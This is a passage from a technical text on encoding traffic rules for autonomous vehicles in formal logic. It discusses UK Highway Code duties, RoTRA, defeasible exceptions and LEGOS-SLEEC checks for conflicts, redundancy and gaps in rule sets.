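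The algorithm compares whole ranges, so it doesn't match up histories by what the other cars do. In the table with *e* and *f*, the values run from 8 to 10 for keeping the distance and from 0 to 10 for following closely. These ranges overlap, so the algorithm discards neither action and finds no duty to keep the distance, although the definition implies one when *f* is a separate agent.

They tried it on a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. The controller could reach the motorway, could reach the exit lane within four steps, and had at least one future without a collision. But it had no duty to avoid collisions, even in the next step, except in a state where it had already abandoned the manoeuvre. Another car could always drive into it, so no action guaranteed safety.

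They then changed the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and another driver was aggressive. When yielding had a high weight, a car passing an entry had a duty to avoid a collision in the next step. When they changed the weights so that refusing to yield was also optimal, the car lost that duty and gained permission to drive aggressively.

These checks show which duties follow from a controller's weights, not whether the controller fulfils them. A controller with bad weights may have so few duties that it can crash without violating any. The method is useful for finding such weights before anybody builds the car, but this requires an independent idea of which duties the car should have.

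### When a plain formula is enough

Someone who only wants to judge recorded drives can reply that they need none of this. They evaluate a formula on a trace and report "satisfied" or "violated", and the "ought" lies in how they use the result. A drive that violates the formula contradicts nothing, because nobody has asserted that the formula is true.

The reply is correct for that purpose, and it also covers duties that follow a violation. One property can require *e* to keep its distance, and another can require it to brake whenever it is too close. If *e* gets too close, the drive violates only the first property if *e* then brakes, and both if it doesn't. Chisholm's puzzle does not arise, because the tester never has to combine the two properties into a single account of what ought to be the case. The properties do need separate verdicts. If a tester joins them with ∧, the drive fails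 as soon as the gap is too small, and the result no longer shows whether the car braked.

Software that reasons about its own duties must also represent them, but it doesn't necessarily need an operator to do so. Karimi and Duggirala's program derives mustStopToYield(x) as an ordinary predicate, which can be true of a car that drives on. The disadvantage is that the "must" in the predicate's name has no meaning in the logic. If a car must brake or change lanes and can't change lanes, it doesn't follow that it must brake unless the programmer adds a rule for that, whereas with ⊙ it follows from the definition.

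The reply fails for norms that depend on what else could have happened. Two traces can be identical even though one driver could have prevented the crash and the other couldn't. A formula about the trace can distinguish them only if it includes a predicate such as CanStopBefore, which somebody calculates from speeds and distances. This calculation is manageable for braking but much harder for "could have avoided provoking the car behind".

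It also fails for permissions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote the sixth rule as an obligation in 2020 and as a permission in 2021. As an obligation, it counts against a car that deliberately waits for a perfect gap. As a permission, it allows the car to wait or to go, so no drive can violate it and a pass-or-fail test has nothing to evaluate. A tester can only check whether another property forbids every drive in which the car uses the permission.

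## The UK Highway Code: duties, advice and exceptions

Obligations also differ in strength. In *The Highway Code*, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" in capitals mark legal requirements, each with a reference to the law behind it. A driver who breaks one commits an offence and risks a fine, penalty points, a driving ban or, in the most serious cases, prison. "Should", "should not" and plain instructions such as "do not" mark advice. Ignoring advice is not an offence in itself, but a court can use it as evidence to establish liability.

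The rule on zebra crossings uses "must" for people on the crossing and "should" for people waiting, which gives two formulas for the ego vehicle *e*:

∀x ∀c ∀t ((Zebra(c) ∧ Pedestrian(x) ∧ On(x, c, t)) → GivesWay(e, x, t))

∀x ∀c ∀t ((Zebra(c) ∧ Pedestrian(x) ∧ WaitingToCross(x, c, t)) → GivesWay(e, x, t))

The arrow has the same truth table in both formulas. A monitor therefore reports "violated" both when a car cuts off a woman on the crossing and when a car passes a man at the kerb, though only the first is an offence. The arrow links a condition to a behaviour, but it can't express how serious it is to omit that behaviour.

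The strength has to go somewhere else. A tester can attach a label to each formula and report two lists of violations. A programmer can use predicates such as Must(e, a) and Should(e, a), where the action a is an object in the domain. Predicates allow formulas about the strengths themselves, such as

∀a (Must(e, a) → Should(e, a))

which makes every legal requirement advisable as well. The reverse arrow would turn all advice into law.

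Neither strength of rule gives *e* a right to go first. According to the Code's chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance". A drafter who writes an implication from "another car should give way to *e*" to "*e* may proceed" therefore adds a permission that the Code doesn't give.

### RoTRA: advice with a label

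*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) presents RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor), a program that advises a car but doesn't drive it. The car sends RoTRA a description of its situation and receives a list of actions labelled "must" or "should". The car's own software then decides what to do with them. A regulator can compare the advice with the car's behaviour without seeing the manufacturer's source code.

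The description has three parts:

- The context is "standard" or "emergency", because most of the Code's rules don't apply in emergencies.
- The beliefs are what the car takes to be true, for example that the light ahead is red.
- The intentions are what the car is about to do, for example approach the light.

Each rule r has the same three parts and a set of labelled actions. It applies in a situation s exactly when

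context(r) = context(s), beliefs(r) ⊆ beliefs(s) and intentions(r) ⊆ intentions(s)

RoTRA collects the actions of every rule that applies. Under Rule 226, for example, drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced. They may also use fog lights, which they must switch off when visibility improves. Collenette and colleagues split this into two lines of Prolog, a programming language built on facts and rules. The first is

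`rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [], [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).`

The empty brackets mean that no particular intention is needed. The second line, r226b, requires the car to switch its fog lights off when it believes `visibilityClear`.

The Code permits drivers to use fog lights in fog, but the UK version of RoTRA has only two labels, neither of them for permissions, so it records the permission as advice. A car that leaves its fog lights off in fog therefore counts as ignoring a recommendation.

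Names also have to match exactly. In the paper's worked example, a car that has left the fog reports `visibility_clear`, but r226b uses `visibilityClear`. Prolog treats these as different names, so r226b as printed doesn't apply. RoTRA still returned the right answer, perhaps because Rule 236 repeats the duty to switch fog lights off.

Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Code by hand. They left out rules that make no sense for software, such as one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others, so the program has 313 rules. A query about a red light took about a millisecond on a desktop computer.

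### One junction rule in three forms

Rule 171 combines the two strengths. If a junction has a stop sign and its white line across the road is solid, drivers must stop before crossing that line. The next sentence is a plain instruction to wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off.

Collenette and colleagues print only the lighting rule as code, but in their format Rule 171 could be

`rule(r171a, standard, [stopSign, solidLineAcross, notYetStopped], [enterJunction], [must-stop_behind_line]).`

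`rule(r171b, standard, [stopSign, solidLineAcross, noSafeGap], [enterJunction], [should-wait]).`

RoTRA evaluates one situation at a time, so it needs the belief `notYetStopped` to record whether the car has already stopped. Without it, RoTRA would keep advising a stopped car that still intended to enter to stop again.

A first-order formula over a whole drive can refer to the earlier stop directly. The "must" part is

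∀j ∀t ((StopSign(j) ∧ SolidLine(j) ∧ Enters(e, j, t)) → ∃s (s < t ∧ StoppedAtLine(e, j, s) ∧ ∀u (s ≤ u < t → Approaching(e, j, u))))

and the "should" part is

∀j ∀t ((StopSign(j) ∧ SolidLine(j) ∧ Enters(e, j, t)) → SafeGap(e, j, t))

The clause about u requires the stop to be part of the same approach. Without it, a car that stopped once, drove round the block and came back could go through the second time without stopping. The labels "must" and "should" remain outside the formulas.

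*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* reproduces an earlier version in temporal logic. In it, if the junction has a stop sign, then always

stop until (safe_gap ∧ (safe_gap until enter))

A car that reaches an empty junction has a safe gap from the start, which fulfils the first "until" immediately. The car can then roll through without stopping and satisfy the formula up to the moment it enters, although a stop sign requires a stop even on an empty road. The formula also combines both sentences of the rule, so a label could apply only to the whole formula.

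### The car that obeys only the law

Collenette and colleagues tried RoTRA with simple simulated cars on a grid. The "reactive" car followed everything RoTRA recommended. The "morally bankrupt" car followed only the "must" actions and otherwise drove as fast as it could. A third car also queried RoTRA about its next predicted state, but it behaved just like the reactive car, probably because the Code's rules already refer to what a driver intends to do.

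Both main types of car obeyed the traffic light. After overtaking, the morally bankrupt car stayed in the overtaking lane. When turning right, it cut in front of oncoming traffic, while the reactive car waited. Collenette and colleagues would fail the morally bankrupt car in a driving test, although they consider its driving technically legal.

That last judgement is doubtful. RoTRA's answer to the simple fog-light query includes `must-drive_care_attention` and `must-consideration_others`, and turning across somebody's path surely breaks at least one of these. The breach went undetected because nobody had defined them, and Collenette and colleagues treat defining consideration as outside the scope of their work. They suggest that following the specific "should" advice can stand in for it in many cases. The right turn supports this, but it is only one scene in a grid world. A student project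 proposal from the University of Manchester (2026) still describes RoTRA as tested only on very simple examples.

### An exception inside the condition

Rule 129, which *Lines and lane markings on the road* reproduces, concerns double white lines where the line nearer the driver is solid. Drivers must not cross or straddle the solid line, but they may cross it, if it is safe, to reach a side road or adjoining premises. If necessary, and provided the road is clear, they may also cross it to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less.

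The speed limit in the exception matters in practice. A driver asked a motoring website whether he could cross the lines on such a road, where he described long queues behind cyclists. Ross (2023), in *Can you overtake cyclists on double white lines?*, answered by quoting Rule 129, under which the queue has to stay behind a cyclist doing 20 km/h.

With only the stationary vehicle and the slow cyclist, and speeds in km/h, the prohibition on crossing is

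∀t ((SolidNearest(e, t) ∧ ¬∃y (Passes(e, y, t) ∧ RoadClear(e, t) ∧ ((Vehicle(y) ∧ speed(y, t) = 0) ∨ (Cyclist(y) ∧ speed(y, t) ≤ 16)))) → ¬Crosses(e, t))

This leaves out "if necessary", so it lets a car cross the line even where it has room to pass the cyclist within its lane. To add horses, the drafter has to insert another "or" inside the innermost brackets. Side roads need a separate clause, because the road there has to be "safe" rather than "clear". With each change, the drafter may misplace a bracket and alter an exception that worked before.

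The formula also gives no answer when information is missing. If a program is given only the fact that the line is solid, it can't derive that *e* must stay on its side until it has proved that *e* isn't passing a stationary vehicle or a slow cyclist.

### The same exception with "unless"

A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it. In the notation of answer set programming, the prohibition becomes

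`mustNotCross(E) :- solidNearest(E), not exception(E).`

As in the right-of-way program, `not` means only that the program can't derive an exception. The exceptions are separate rules:

`exception(E) :- passes(E, Y), stationaryVehicle(Y), roadClear(E).`

`exception(E) :- passes(E, Y), slowCyclist(Y), roadClear(E).`

Horses take one more line of the same form, and nobody has to touch the others. Now let the facts arrive one at a time:

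| New fact | Must *e* stay on its side of the line? |
|---|---|
| The nearer line is solid | yes |
| *e* is about to pass a cyclist doing 12 km/h | yes |
| The road ahead is clear | no |

Adding the third fact removes a conclusion, just as one car's duty to wait ended when another car left the intersection. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that a new premise can't remove a conclusion, because every step of the existing proof remains valid.

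The ability to withdraw conclusions is the more fundamental of the two advantages. A careful drafter can avoid most of the rewriting in classical logic too, by putting a predicate Exception(e, t) in the main formula and defining it separately. But the definition must be a complete list of the exceptions, or nobody could prove that none applies, so it has to change with each new exception. The two versions give the same verdict once a drive is over and every fact is known, but they differ while the car is still driving with partial information.

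Using `not` in the wrong place is also dangerous when information is partial. If the drafter replaced `roadClear(E)` with `not oncoming(E)`, a car with a broken forward sensor would detect no oncoming traffic and be permitted to cross. It is safer to presume the prohibition and require positive evidence for the permission.

Defeasible rules can also be written by ranking them, so that a stronger rule defeats a weaker one. Collenette and colleagues found such a ranking implicit in the Code, where a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules, but they did not build it into RoTRA. RoTRA also cannot withdraw advice when a car adds a belief, because adding beliefs can only make more rules apply. It can drop advice when the context changes to "emergency". Any other exception has to be written as a belief with a negative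 name, such as `vehicleDoesntFitsInCentralReservation`, which appears in one of their queries.

*Using the road* shows why keeping exceptions separate suits the Code. Rule 165 bans overtaking that would involve crossing a solid line, and adds "but see Rule 129". Making `exception(E)` a shared predicate lets both rules use the same list of exceptions, whereas writing the exceptions into each rule's condition creates two copies that somebody has to keep consistent.

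### Exceptions at a red light and a stop sign

Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, put a German exception inside the formula. They use metric temporal logic, a temporal logic with time limits. A car at a red light must stop before the line, but it may have to cross the line to let an emergency vehicle through. In first-order terms, their formula is

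∀t ((AtJunction(e, t) ∧ RedLight(e, t)) → ((LineAhead(e, t) ∧ Stopped(e, t)) ∨ (PriorityBehind(e, t) ∧ CrossesLine(e, t))))

The paper describes a car that stays put in front of an emergency vehicle as violating the rule. As printed, however, the formula accepts that car, because staying put makes the first half of the "or" true. An "or" can permit crossing the line but can't require it. To match the paper's description, the condition would have to require the car to cross if an emergency vehicle is behind it and to stop otherwise.

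The groundings have a similar gap. Manas and Paschke define "in front of" as being in the same lane and at most 1 metre apart, and they suggest defining "behind" similarly. Distance is the same in both directions, so a car that has stopped half a metre past the line also counts as having the line in front of it.

They tested this exception and one other, in which a car must stop for a pedestrian at a crossing despite a green light. For each, they used two recorded or hand-edited drives, one that followed the exception and one that didn't. They report that the monitor could check such drives second by second, at about 2.7 seconds per rule. They say this may be too slow for a moving car and suggest running the check only when an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian is present. Four drives with known answers are enough for a demonstration but give little evidence of how often the monitor would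 be wrong on ordinary roads. In the drive that didn't follow the emergency-vehicle exception, they left the emergency vehicle's path unchanged, so it hit the waiting car, whereas a real driver would have braked.

Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, write exceptions as separate rules. They write the Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog. Their version of Rule 171 requires a vehicle to stop behind the line unless "there is an exception for the vehicle". One rule grants an exception to emergency vehicles, and another to any vehicle that has a justification.

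Any justification satisfies the rule as written, whether the car is running late or taking a patient to hospital. Sartor and Wyner leave assessing the justification to a later stage, in which a "validator", the counterpart of a police officer or judge, receives a report of the violation from a camera and the reasons from the car, and decides whether to impose a penalty.

The car also has a limited number of penalty points. It may consider breaking a "must" rule only if it has enough points left to cover the penalty, and each time it breaks one, its willingness to break rules falls by the fraction penalty/points. With 12 points, a penalty of 3 and a willingness of 0.4, the new willingness is 0.4 − (3/12) × 0.4 = 0.3. This resembles how some people drive, but it treats a duty as something the car can break in exchange for points. It also doesn't protect "should" rules, which have no penalty.

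Sartor and Wyner add a safeguard that makes a car follow the rules that would prevent a collision if it perceives somebody it might hit. If it perceives nobody, it may skip the stop, but drivers have to stop at such junctions partly because of people they haven't seen yet. The system is a proof of concept, and Sartor and Wyner give no test figures.

### Checking drives against the rules on overtaking

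An assertion is a condition that a program checks against recorded data. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) turns rules of the Code into four kinds of assertion. An invariant must hold at every step of the recording. An execution condition must hold at one step, such as the moment a car crosses the centre line. Pre-conditions and post-conditions apply to the steps before and after it. Each assertion is a query to a database that stores the positions and shapes of lanes and vehicles.

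Harper and colleagues' simulation tests one clause of Rule 162, under which drivers should make sure "the road is sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. To quantify "sufficiently", they modelled the whole manoeuvre (pulling out, passing and cutting back in) and calculated how far away an oncoming car has to be when the manoeuvre begins. This distance depends on driving style, so they used three styles, from relaxed to aggressive. An aggressive driver needs less road because they leave smaller gaps and steer more sharply.

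In each of three runs in the CARLA simulator, a car passed a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another came towards it at the same speed. Only the starting distance of the oncoming car changed. Comparing three runs with three styles gave nine checks, of which six failed:

| Distance to oncoming car | Outcome | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.4 m | safe | fail | pass | pass |
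| 58.3 m | missed by less than 1 m | fail | fail | pass |
| 35.6 m | head-on collision | fail | fail | fail |

The simulated car always followed the same path, which roughly matched the nominal style, and the results in the nominal column agree with what happened. A tester who doesn't know the car's plans has to guess the style, and would fail a safe drive by guessing "relaxed" or pass a near miss by guessing "aggressive". The failures therefore show how much the verdict on a single drive can depend on the car's planned style, not that six drives were dangerous.

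Some clauses can't be tested from outside. Under Rule 163, drivers should not assume that they can simply follow an overtaking vehicle, but a trace of a car's behaviour doesn't record what its driver assumed.

Harper and colleagues also analysed a video of a human driver who pulled out to overtake and then had to abort. They checked four conditions based on stopping distances, assuming that everybody drove at the speed limit because the video gave no speeds. All four held at first. About six seconds in, an oncoming car appeared from behind a dip and a bend, and the three conditions involving that car failed at the same time. The detector then lost the car in the rain for a few frames, and the verdict briefly returned to "pass".

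At the start of that manoeuvre, a check that "every oncoming car is far enough away" would have passed because no oncoming car was visible. Harper and colleagues conclude that the driver should have treated the distance to the end of the visible road as the available distance. The logical formula needs an imaginary car at the limit of sight, so that "for all" applies to at least one car.

### The careful and competent driver

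All these projects had difficulty with words such as "safe", "clear" and "considerate". A similar phrase, "careful and competent human drivers", is central to British law on self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as such drivers. In June 2025 the government called for evidence on what the principles should contain.

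The standard is ambiguous as well as vague. It could mean that the software handles every situation at least as well as a careful driver would, or that its overall record is at least as good. A fleet that crashes half as often as careful drivers, but sometimes hits a cyclist any careful driver would have seen, meets the standard on the second reading but not the first.

The best argument for numerical thresholds is that the software will contain numbers anyway. A planner needs a figure to determine whether a four-second gap is enough, and if the law doesn't set that figure, a manufacturer whose passengers want to arrive sooner will. Published figures also allow testing before anybody gets hurt. This would support the safety case that Harper and colleagues outline, in which a vehicle that satisfies all the rules a human driver has to follow should be acceptable, or at least legal.

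The morally bankrupt car shows the danger of relying on that, because it followed every "must" rule that somebody had made precise and still drove badly. A precise definition can also leave out something important. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* defines a safe gap as a free space at least as long as the ego vehicle, and its formula doesn't include how fast the next car is approaching. A judge can decide without a formula that it was careless for a car to pull out into a five-metre gap in front of a speeding lorry, and can also excuse a car that broke a threshold to avoid a child.

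But judges decide after the event and one case at a time, which suits human drivers better than software. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a bad threshold may be in every car of a fleet long before the first ruling.

A reasonable compromise is to let thresholds count against a drive without letting them clear it:

`careless(D) :- belowThreshold(D), not justified(D).`

The government sets the thresholds, and a court decides what counts as a justification. A court can also add `careless(D)` as a fact about a drive D when no threshold covers what the car did. This is similar to how courts can already use the Code's "should" rules. Ignoring the advice is evidence against a driver, but a driver who follows all of it may still have driven badly.

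## Checking a set of norms for conflicts and gaps

A car has to obey all of its norms at once, but a lawyer, an ethicist and an engineer may each write sensible rules that conflict when combined, or that miss a case each of them thought another had covered. Reading through thirty rules with as many conditions is an unreliable way to find these problems. If the writers all use the same formal language, a solver can search for them before anyone builds the car.

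One language for this purpose expresses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), these rules determine how a system responds to particular conditions and do not set its overall goals. The full pattern is

when *trigger* then *response* within *time* unless *condition* otherwise *fallback*

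Only "when" and "then" are required. The trigger is an event, which happens at an instant and has a capitalised name such as AmbulanceBehind. It can come with conditions on measures, which have a value at every moment and lower-case names such as riskLevel. "Unless" makes the rule defeasible by cancelling the response or replacing it with another. "Otherwise" introduces what to do if the response doesn't come in time. A response can also be a prohibition, so "not MoveForward within 8 seconds" forbids moving forward for all eight seconds. Without a time limit, the response is due at the same instant as the trigger.

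### A published rule and its formula

The University of Toronto maintains a collection of such rule sets, each in a first version and a corrected one. One of them, the University of Toronto's *AutoCar (Autonomous Car)*, is for a car that recognises emergency vehicles and makes way for them. Its writers worked from a software requirements document, which assumes good weather, distinct lane markings and a clear view of every object around the car. Rule R8 is about obstacles, and its main part is

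`when CarDriving and {objectInPath} then TemporarilyStopCar`

The object can be a pedestrian, an animal or a stationary vehicle. Three "unless" clauses then replace the stop with another response. In order, they apply if the risk is more than low, if the road has only one lane, and if nothing is in the car's path. When more than one "unless" applies, the last one wins, so the rule unfolds into four cases:

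- On a road with one lane, the car turns on its hazard lights and stops, whatever the risk.
- With several lanes and a low risk, it stops.
- With several lanes and a higher risk, it changes lanes.
- If there is an object in its path and there is no object in its path, it drives on.

The last case can never arise. The requirements document specifies that the car should stop until the object has gone and then continue, but SLEEC rules have no "until". According to a comment on a similar rule about red lights, "unless" is used in place of "until". The substitution doesn't work here because the rule evaluates its conditions at the instant of the trigger, when the object is still there.

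Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate SLEEC rules into FOL*, a first-order logic that quantifies over relational objects. A relational object resembles a row in a table. It belongs to a class and has attributes, one of which here is a time. Every type of event is a class, and an object of the class Measures holds the value of every measure at one moment. The second case of R8 becomes

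∀d : CarDriving ∃m : Measures (m.time = d.time ∧ ((m.objectInPath ∧ m.multipleLanes ∧ m.riskLevel = low) → ∃s : TemporarilyStopCar (s.time = d.time)))

For every driving event d, there is a set of measurements m (a Measures object) from the same moment, and if m shows an object ahead, several lanes and a low risk, then a stopping event s also happens at that moment. If the rule allowed three seconds for the stop, the time condition on s would be d.time ≤ s.time ≤ d.time + 3. A separate axiom makes any two Measures objects with the same time identical. Without it, the solver could satisfy the rule by adding a second set of measurements for that moment in which the road is clear.

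The variables range over events and measurements but not over road users, so no rule can track a particular person crossing the road. R8 also has a gap if the software records CarDriving only once, when the car sets off. If a child steps out five seconds later, no driving event coincides with the child's appearance, so R8 requires nothing.

### Four of the five checks

The tool LEGOS-SLEEC checks a rule set for five kinds of problem. All five depend on which traces the rules accept, meaning the traces that violate none of them. The examples here are illustrations and don't come from a published rule set. Two of the rules recur:

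HOLD: `when PersonAhead then not MoveForward within 8 seconds`

CLEAR: `when AmbulanceBehind then MoveForward within 5 seconds`

A rule is in vacuous conflict if no accepted trace triggers it. Suppose somebody adds this rule to HOLD:

`when PersonAhead then MoveForward within 5 seconds`

Every trace with a person ahead now violates one of the two norms. The pair is still consistent in the ordinary sense, because a drive down an empty street satisfies both. A solver that only looked for a trace satisfying both would therefore miss the conflict.

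A rule is redundant if deleting it would not let in any new traces. The third of these rules is redundant:

`when PersonAhead then Brake within 1 second`
`when Brake then HazardLights within 1 second`
`when PersonAhead then HazardLights within 3 seconds`

The first two rules together already require the lights to come on within two seconds, so the third is redundant. It would add something if it allowed only one second. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes another method, which uses a model checker to compare rules in pairs. It would miss this redundancy because neither of the first two rules implies the third by itself. Redundancy is mostly untidy rather than dangerous, but somebody may later change one copy of a duty and forget the other. In AutoCar, two rules against recording people without their consent were identical,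 and the writers deleted one.

The other two checks need extra input. For over-restriction, somebody writes down a purpose, a behaviour that the rules should leave possible. The rules are too restrictive if no accepted trace shows it:

`when PersonAhead then Park`
`when Park then not Drive within 10 minutes`

With these rules, a car can't achieve the purpose "exists PersonAhead while Drive within 1 minute", which means driving again within a minute of meeting a pedestrian. A single accepted trace is enough to pass this check, so rules that pass could still hold the car up on almost every real street.

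To check for insufficiency, someone first writes down a concern, which is a behaviour that the rules should prevent. The rules are insufficient if an accepted trace contains that behaviour. For example, HOLD and CLEAR are insufficient for the concern "exists PersonAtKerb while MoveForward within 2 seconds". The tool would return a trace in which a person stands at the kerb at time 0 and the car pulls away at time 1. This trace violates neither rule because neither mentions people at the kerb.

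### A person in front and an ambulance behind

The fifth problem, situational conflict, is the hardest to find by reading. Suppose *e* is standing at the head of a queue with HOLD and CLEAR as its rules, and two things happen:

| Time | Event | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | An ambulance comes up behind *e* | move forward by 5 s |
| 2 s | A person steps out in front of *e*, which has not moved yet | don't move forward from 2 s to 10 s |

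At 2 seconds, *e* has not violated any rule. But the time left for moving forward, from 2 to 5 seconds, lies entirely inside the forbidden period, so whatever *e* does next violates a rule. A rule is in situational conflict if it can be triggered after a history without violations in such a way that every continuation violates some rule, as happens here. Each of the two rules is easy to obey on its own, so there is no vacuous conflict.

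Timing decides whether they clash. Let the ambulance arrive at A seconds and the person step out at P seconds, with *e* still stationary when the second of these happens. The deadline for moving is A + 5, and the prohibition runs from P to P + 8. The rules conflict exactly when

P − 5 ≤ A ≤ P + 3

If the ambulance arrives four seconds after the person steps out, *e* can wait for the prohibition to end and still have one second to move.

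Adding "unless personOnCrossing" to CLEAR removes the conflict when the person steps out before the ambulance arrives. In the table, however, the crossing is empty when the ambulance arrives, so the exception doesn't apply and the conflict still occurs two seconds later.

A fallback removes the conflict in both orders:

`when AmbulanceBehind then MoveForward within 5 seconds otherwise MoveForward within 15 seconds`

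If *e* hasn't moved after 5 seconds, a second period begins and lasts until 20 seconds, and HOLD ends within it, at 10 seconds. But a SLEEC fallback applies even when the car has no reason to delay, so a car with nobody in front of it could also keep the ambulance waiting for 20 seconds without violating any rule. The repaired rules are consistent, but they are worse for the patient in the ambulance. The next chapter discusses the moral question of which duty should take priority.

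The tool can find this conflict only because both rules mention the same event, which one requires and the other forbids. AutoCar has a similar conflict that the tool can't detect. Its rule R12 requires the car to change lanes for an ambulance behind it when there are several lanes and the risk is low. If a pedestrian is also in the car's path, R8 requires it to stop at the same instant. A car can't do both, but the logic treats TemporarilyStopCar and ChangeLanes as separate events that can happen at the same time. For the tool to detect the conflict, someone would first have to add `when TemporarilyStopCar then not ChangeLanes`.

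### How the solver searches

The tool turns each check into a formula and tests whether the formula can be satisfied. To check for insufficiency, it combines the rules with the concern, and any solution is a trace that shows the gap. To check for a vacuous conflict, it combines the rules with the statement that the suspect rule is triggered, and the conflict exists if there is no solution.

"For all" and "there exists" range over events, and nobody knows in advance how many events a solution needs. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (Mohamed, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the solver, LEGOS, handles this difficulty. LEGOS starts with a small domain of events and writes two versions of the formula without quantifiers, a loose one (an over-approximation) that has at least as many solutions as the original and a strict one (an under-approximation)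 that has at most as many.

In the vacuous conflict described above, one rule requires *e* to move within 5 seconds of meeting a person, while HOLD forbids it from moving for 8 seconds. The domain starts with one event, PersonAhead at time 0.

1. The loose version lets events outside the domain fulfil a "there exists", but applies each "for all" only to events inside it. Some unnamed MoveForward event can therefore fulfil the first rule, and HOLD doesn't apply to it yet. The loose version has a solution.
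2. The strict version allows no events outside the domain. The required MoveForward event is missing, so the strict version has no solution.
3. The solver works out the smallest addition that would help, here one MoveForward event, and adds it to the domain.
4. HOLD now applies to the new event, which has to happen by 5 seconds and not before 8 seconds have passed. Even the loose version has no solution.

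The loose version has no solution, and every solution of the original formula would also solve it, so no trace of any length works. Without HOLD, the strict version would have had a solution at step 4, and the solver would have stopped there with a genuine trace.

A search through small domains can prove that a solution exists or that none does, but it may never end. Feng and colleagues give a formula in which every object needs another with a larger value. No finite domain satisfies it, but the loose version always has a solution, because an object not yet added might have the larger value. The user has to stop such a search at some bound, and finding no solution with up to 50 events doesn't rule out one with 51.

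The check for situational conflicts is also limited because it looks only for a rule whose response is already blocked when the rule is triggered. Feng and colleagues point out that it misses "transitive" conflicts, in which the rules make a later event unavoidable and that event blocks the response. Any conflict the check reports is real, but there may still be conflicts when it reports none.

### What the tool found

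Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine rule sets with 233 rules in total, for systems such as care robots and a drone that looks for tree diseases. Two of the sets, AutoCar and SafeSCAD, concern road vehicles. SafeSCAD monitors whether a driver who shares control with the car is paying attention.

| | AutoCar | SafeSCAD | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 19 | 28 | 233 |
| Vacuous conflicts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
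| Situational conflicts | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Redundant rules | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Purposes ruled out | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Concerns not prevented | 9 | 4 | 38 |
| Run time | 27.7 s | 42.4 s | 20.3 to 46 s |

These issues total 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The writers dismissed six other reported concerns as spurious because they had worded the concerns too generally.

The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence for the tool, because the writers had already gone through the rules together by hand and still missed them. That earlier review probably explains why no vacuous conflicts were left. Each situational conflict involved two or three rules and depended on the values of two or three measures out of 20 to 33, so a human reader would have had to think of the right combination to find it. The study doesn't show how many problems the tool missed. The eight people who wrote the rules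 and judged the results also co-wrote the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from those who developed the method.

The repairs mostly added rules. AutoCar gained 20, more than it had at the start. Filling a gap can also create a conflict. According to the notes in the corrected rule set, three of the four repairs for situational conflicts changed rules that the writers had added or revised to deal with earlier problems. Users of the tool therefore have to rerun all the checks after each repair.

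*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study of the tool's first version with eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a doctor. The paper covers 233 rules and reports 40 issues. Participants complained that the tool didn't point out typing errors or undefined events, so they had to guess why a rule failed. They also complained that its explanations listed the value of every measure at every moment, when only a few mattered.

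Kolyakov and colleagues then built an editor that catches such errors, and they shortened the explanations to include only the relevant measures. In a test with four people, each resolved problems faster with the new version than with the old one. This is weak evidence because each person worked on different cases with the two versions, and some people were much faster than others. For example, on a conflict in the rules for a care robot, the doctor was faster with the old version than the engineer and the philosopher were with the new one.

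Since FOL* needs a special solver, Mohamed and colleagues asked whether a general-purpose one could do the job. They took 1,362 problems generated from SLEEC rules and gave each method 20 seconds per problem:

| Method | Solution found | Proved to have none | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGOS | 1,204 | 158 | 0 |
| Ordinary quantifiers, solver z3 | 282 | 158 | 922 |
| Set-bounded quantifiers, solver cvc5 | 1,189 | 138 | 35 |

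An ordinary quantifier ranges over everything, so a solver has to guess which objects to try. A set-bounded quantifier ranges over a given finite set, such as all braking events in the trace. "Every x in the set S satisfies φ" then means that the subset of S satisfying φ equals S, and "some x in S satisfies φ" means that this subset isn't empty. This removes the quantifiers, so the solver only has to reason about sets. Three other encodings with ordinary quantifiers, all in cvc5, left between 875 and 1,215 problems unsolved.

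LEGOS solved every problem, so searches that never end seem to be rare for rules of this kind. The encoding with set-bounded quantifiers solved almost as many and was faster on those it could solve. The comparison also exposed soundness bugs in the tool's translation into FOL*, one caused by clashing variable names. A soundness bug can make a solver report a proof of something false, which is a good reason to run two independent encodings before relying on a proof that a set of driving rules has no faults.

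### Norms that nobody wrote down

Insufficiency is the only one of the five checks that looks for missing norms, and it finds only those whose absence would permit a listed concern. AutoCar's twelve concerns cover matters such as red lights, ambulances and the privacy of people on camera, but none mentions an object in the car's path. If somebody deleted R8, the car would lose its duty to stop for pedestrians, and the check would report nothing new.

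The privacy concerns show how narrow the check can be even when somebody has thought of the problem. One concern is that the car records people without their consent as it changes speed. To prevent this and similar cases, the writers added twelve rules of the form

`when ChangeSpeed and (not {peopleConsentObtained}) then not RecordPeople`

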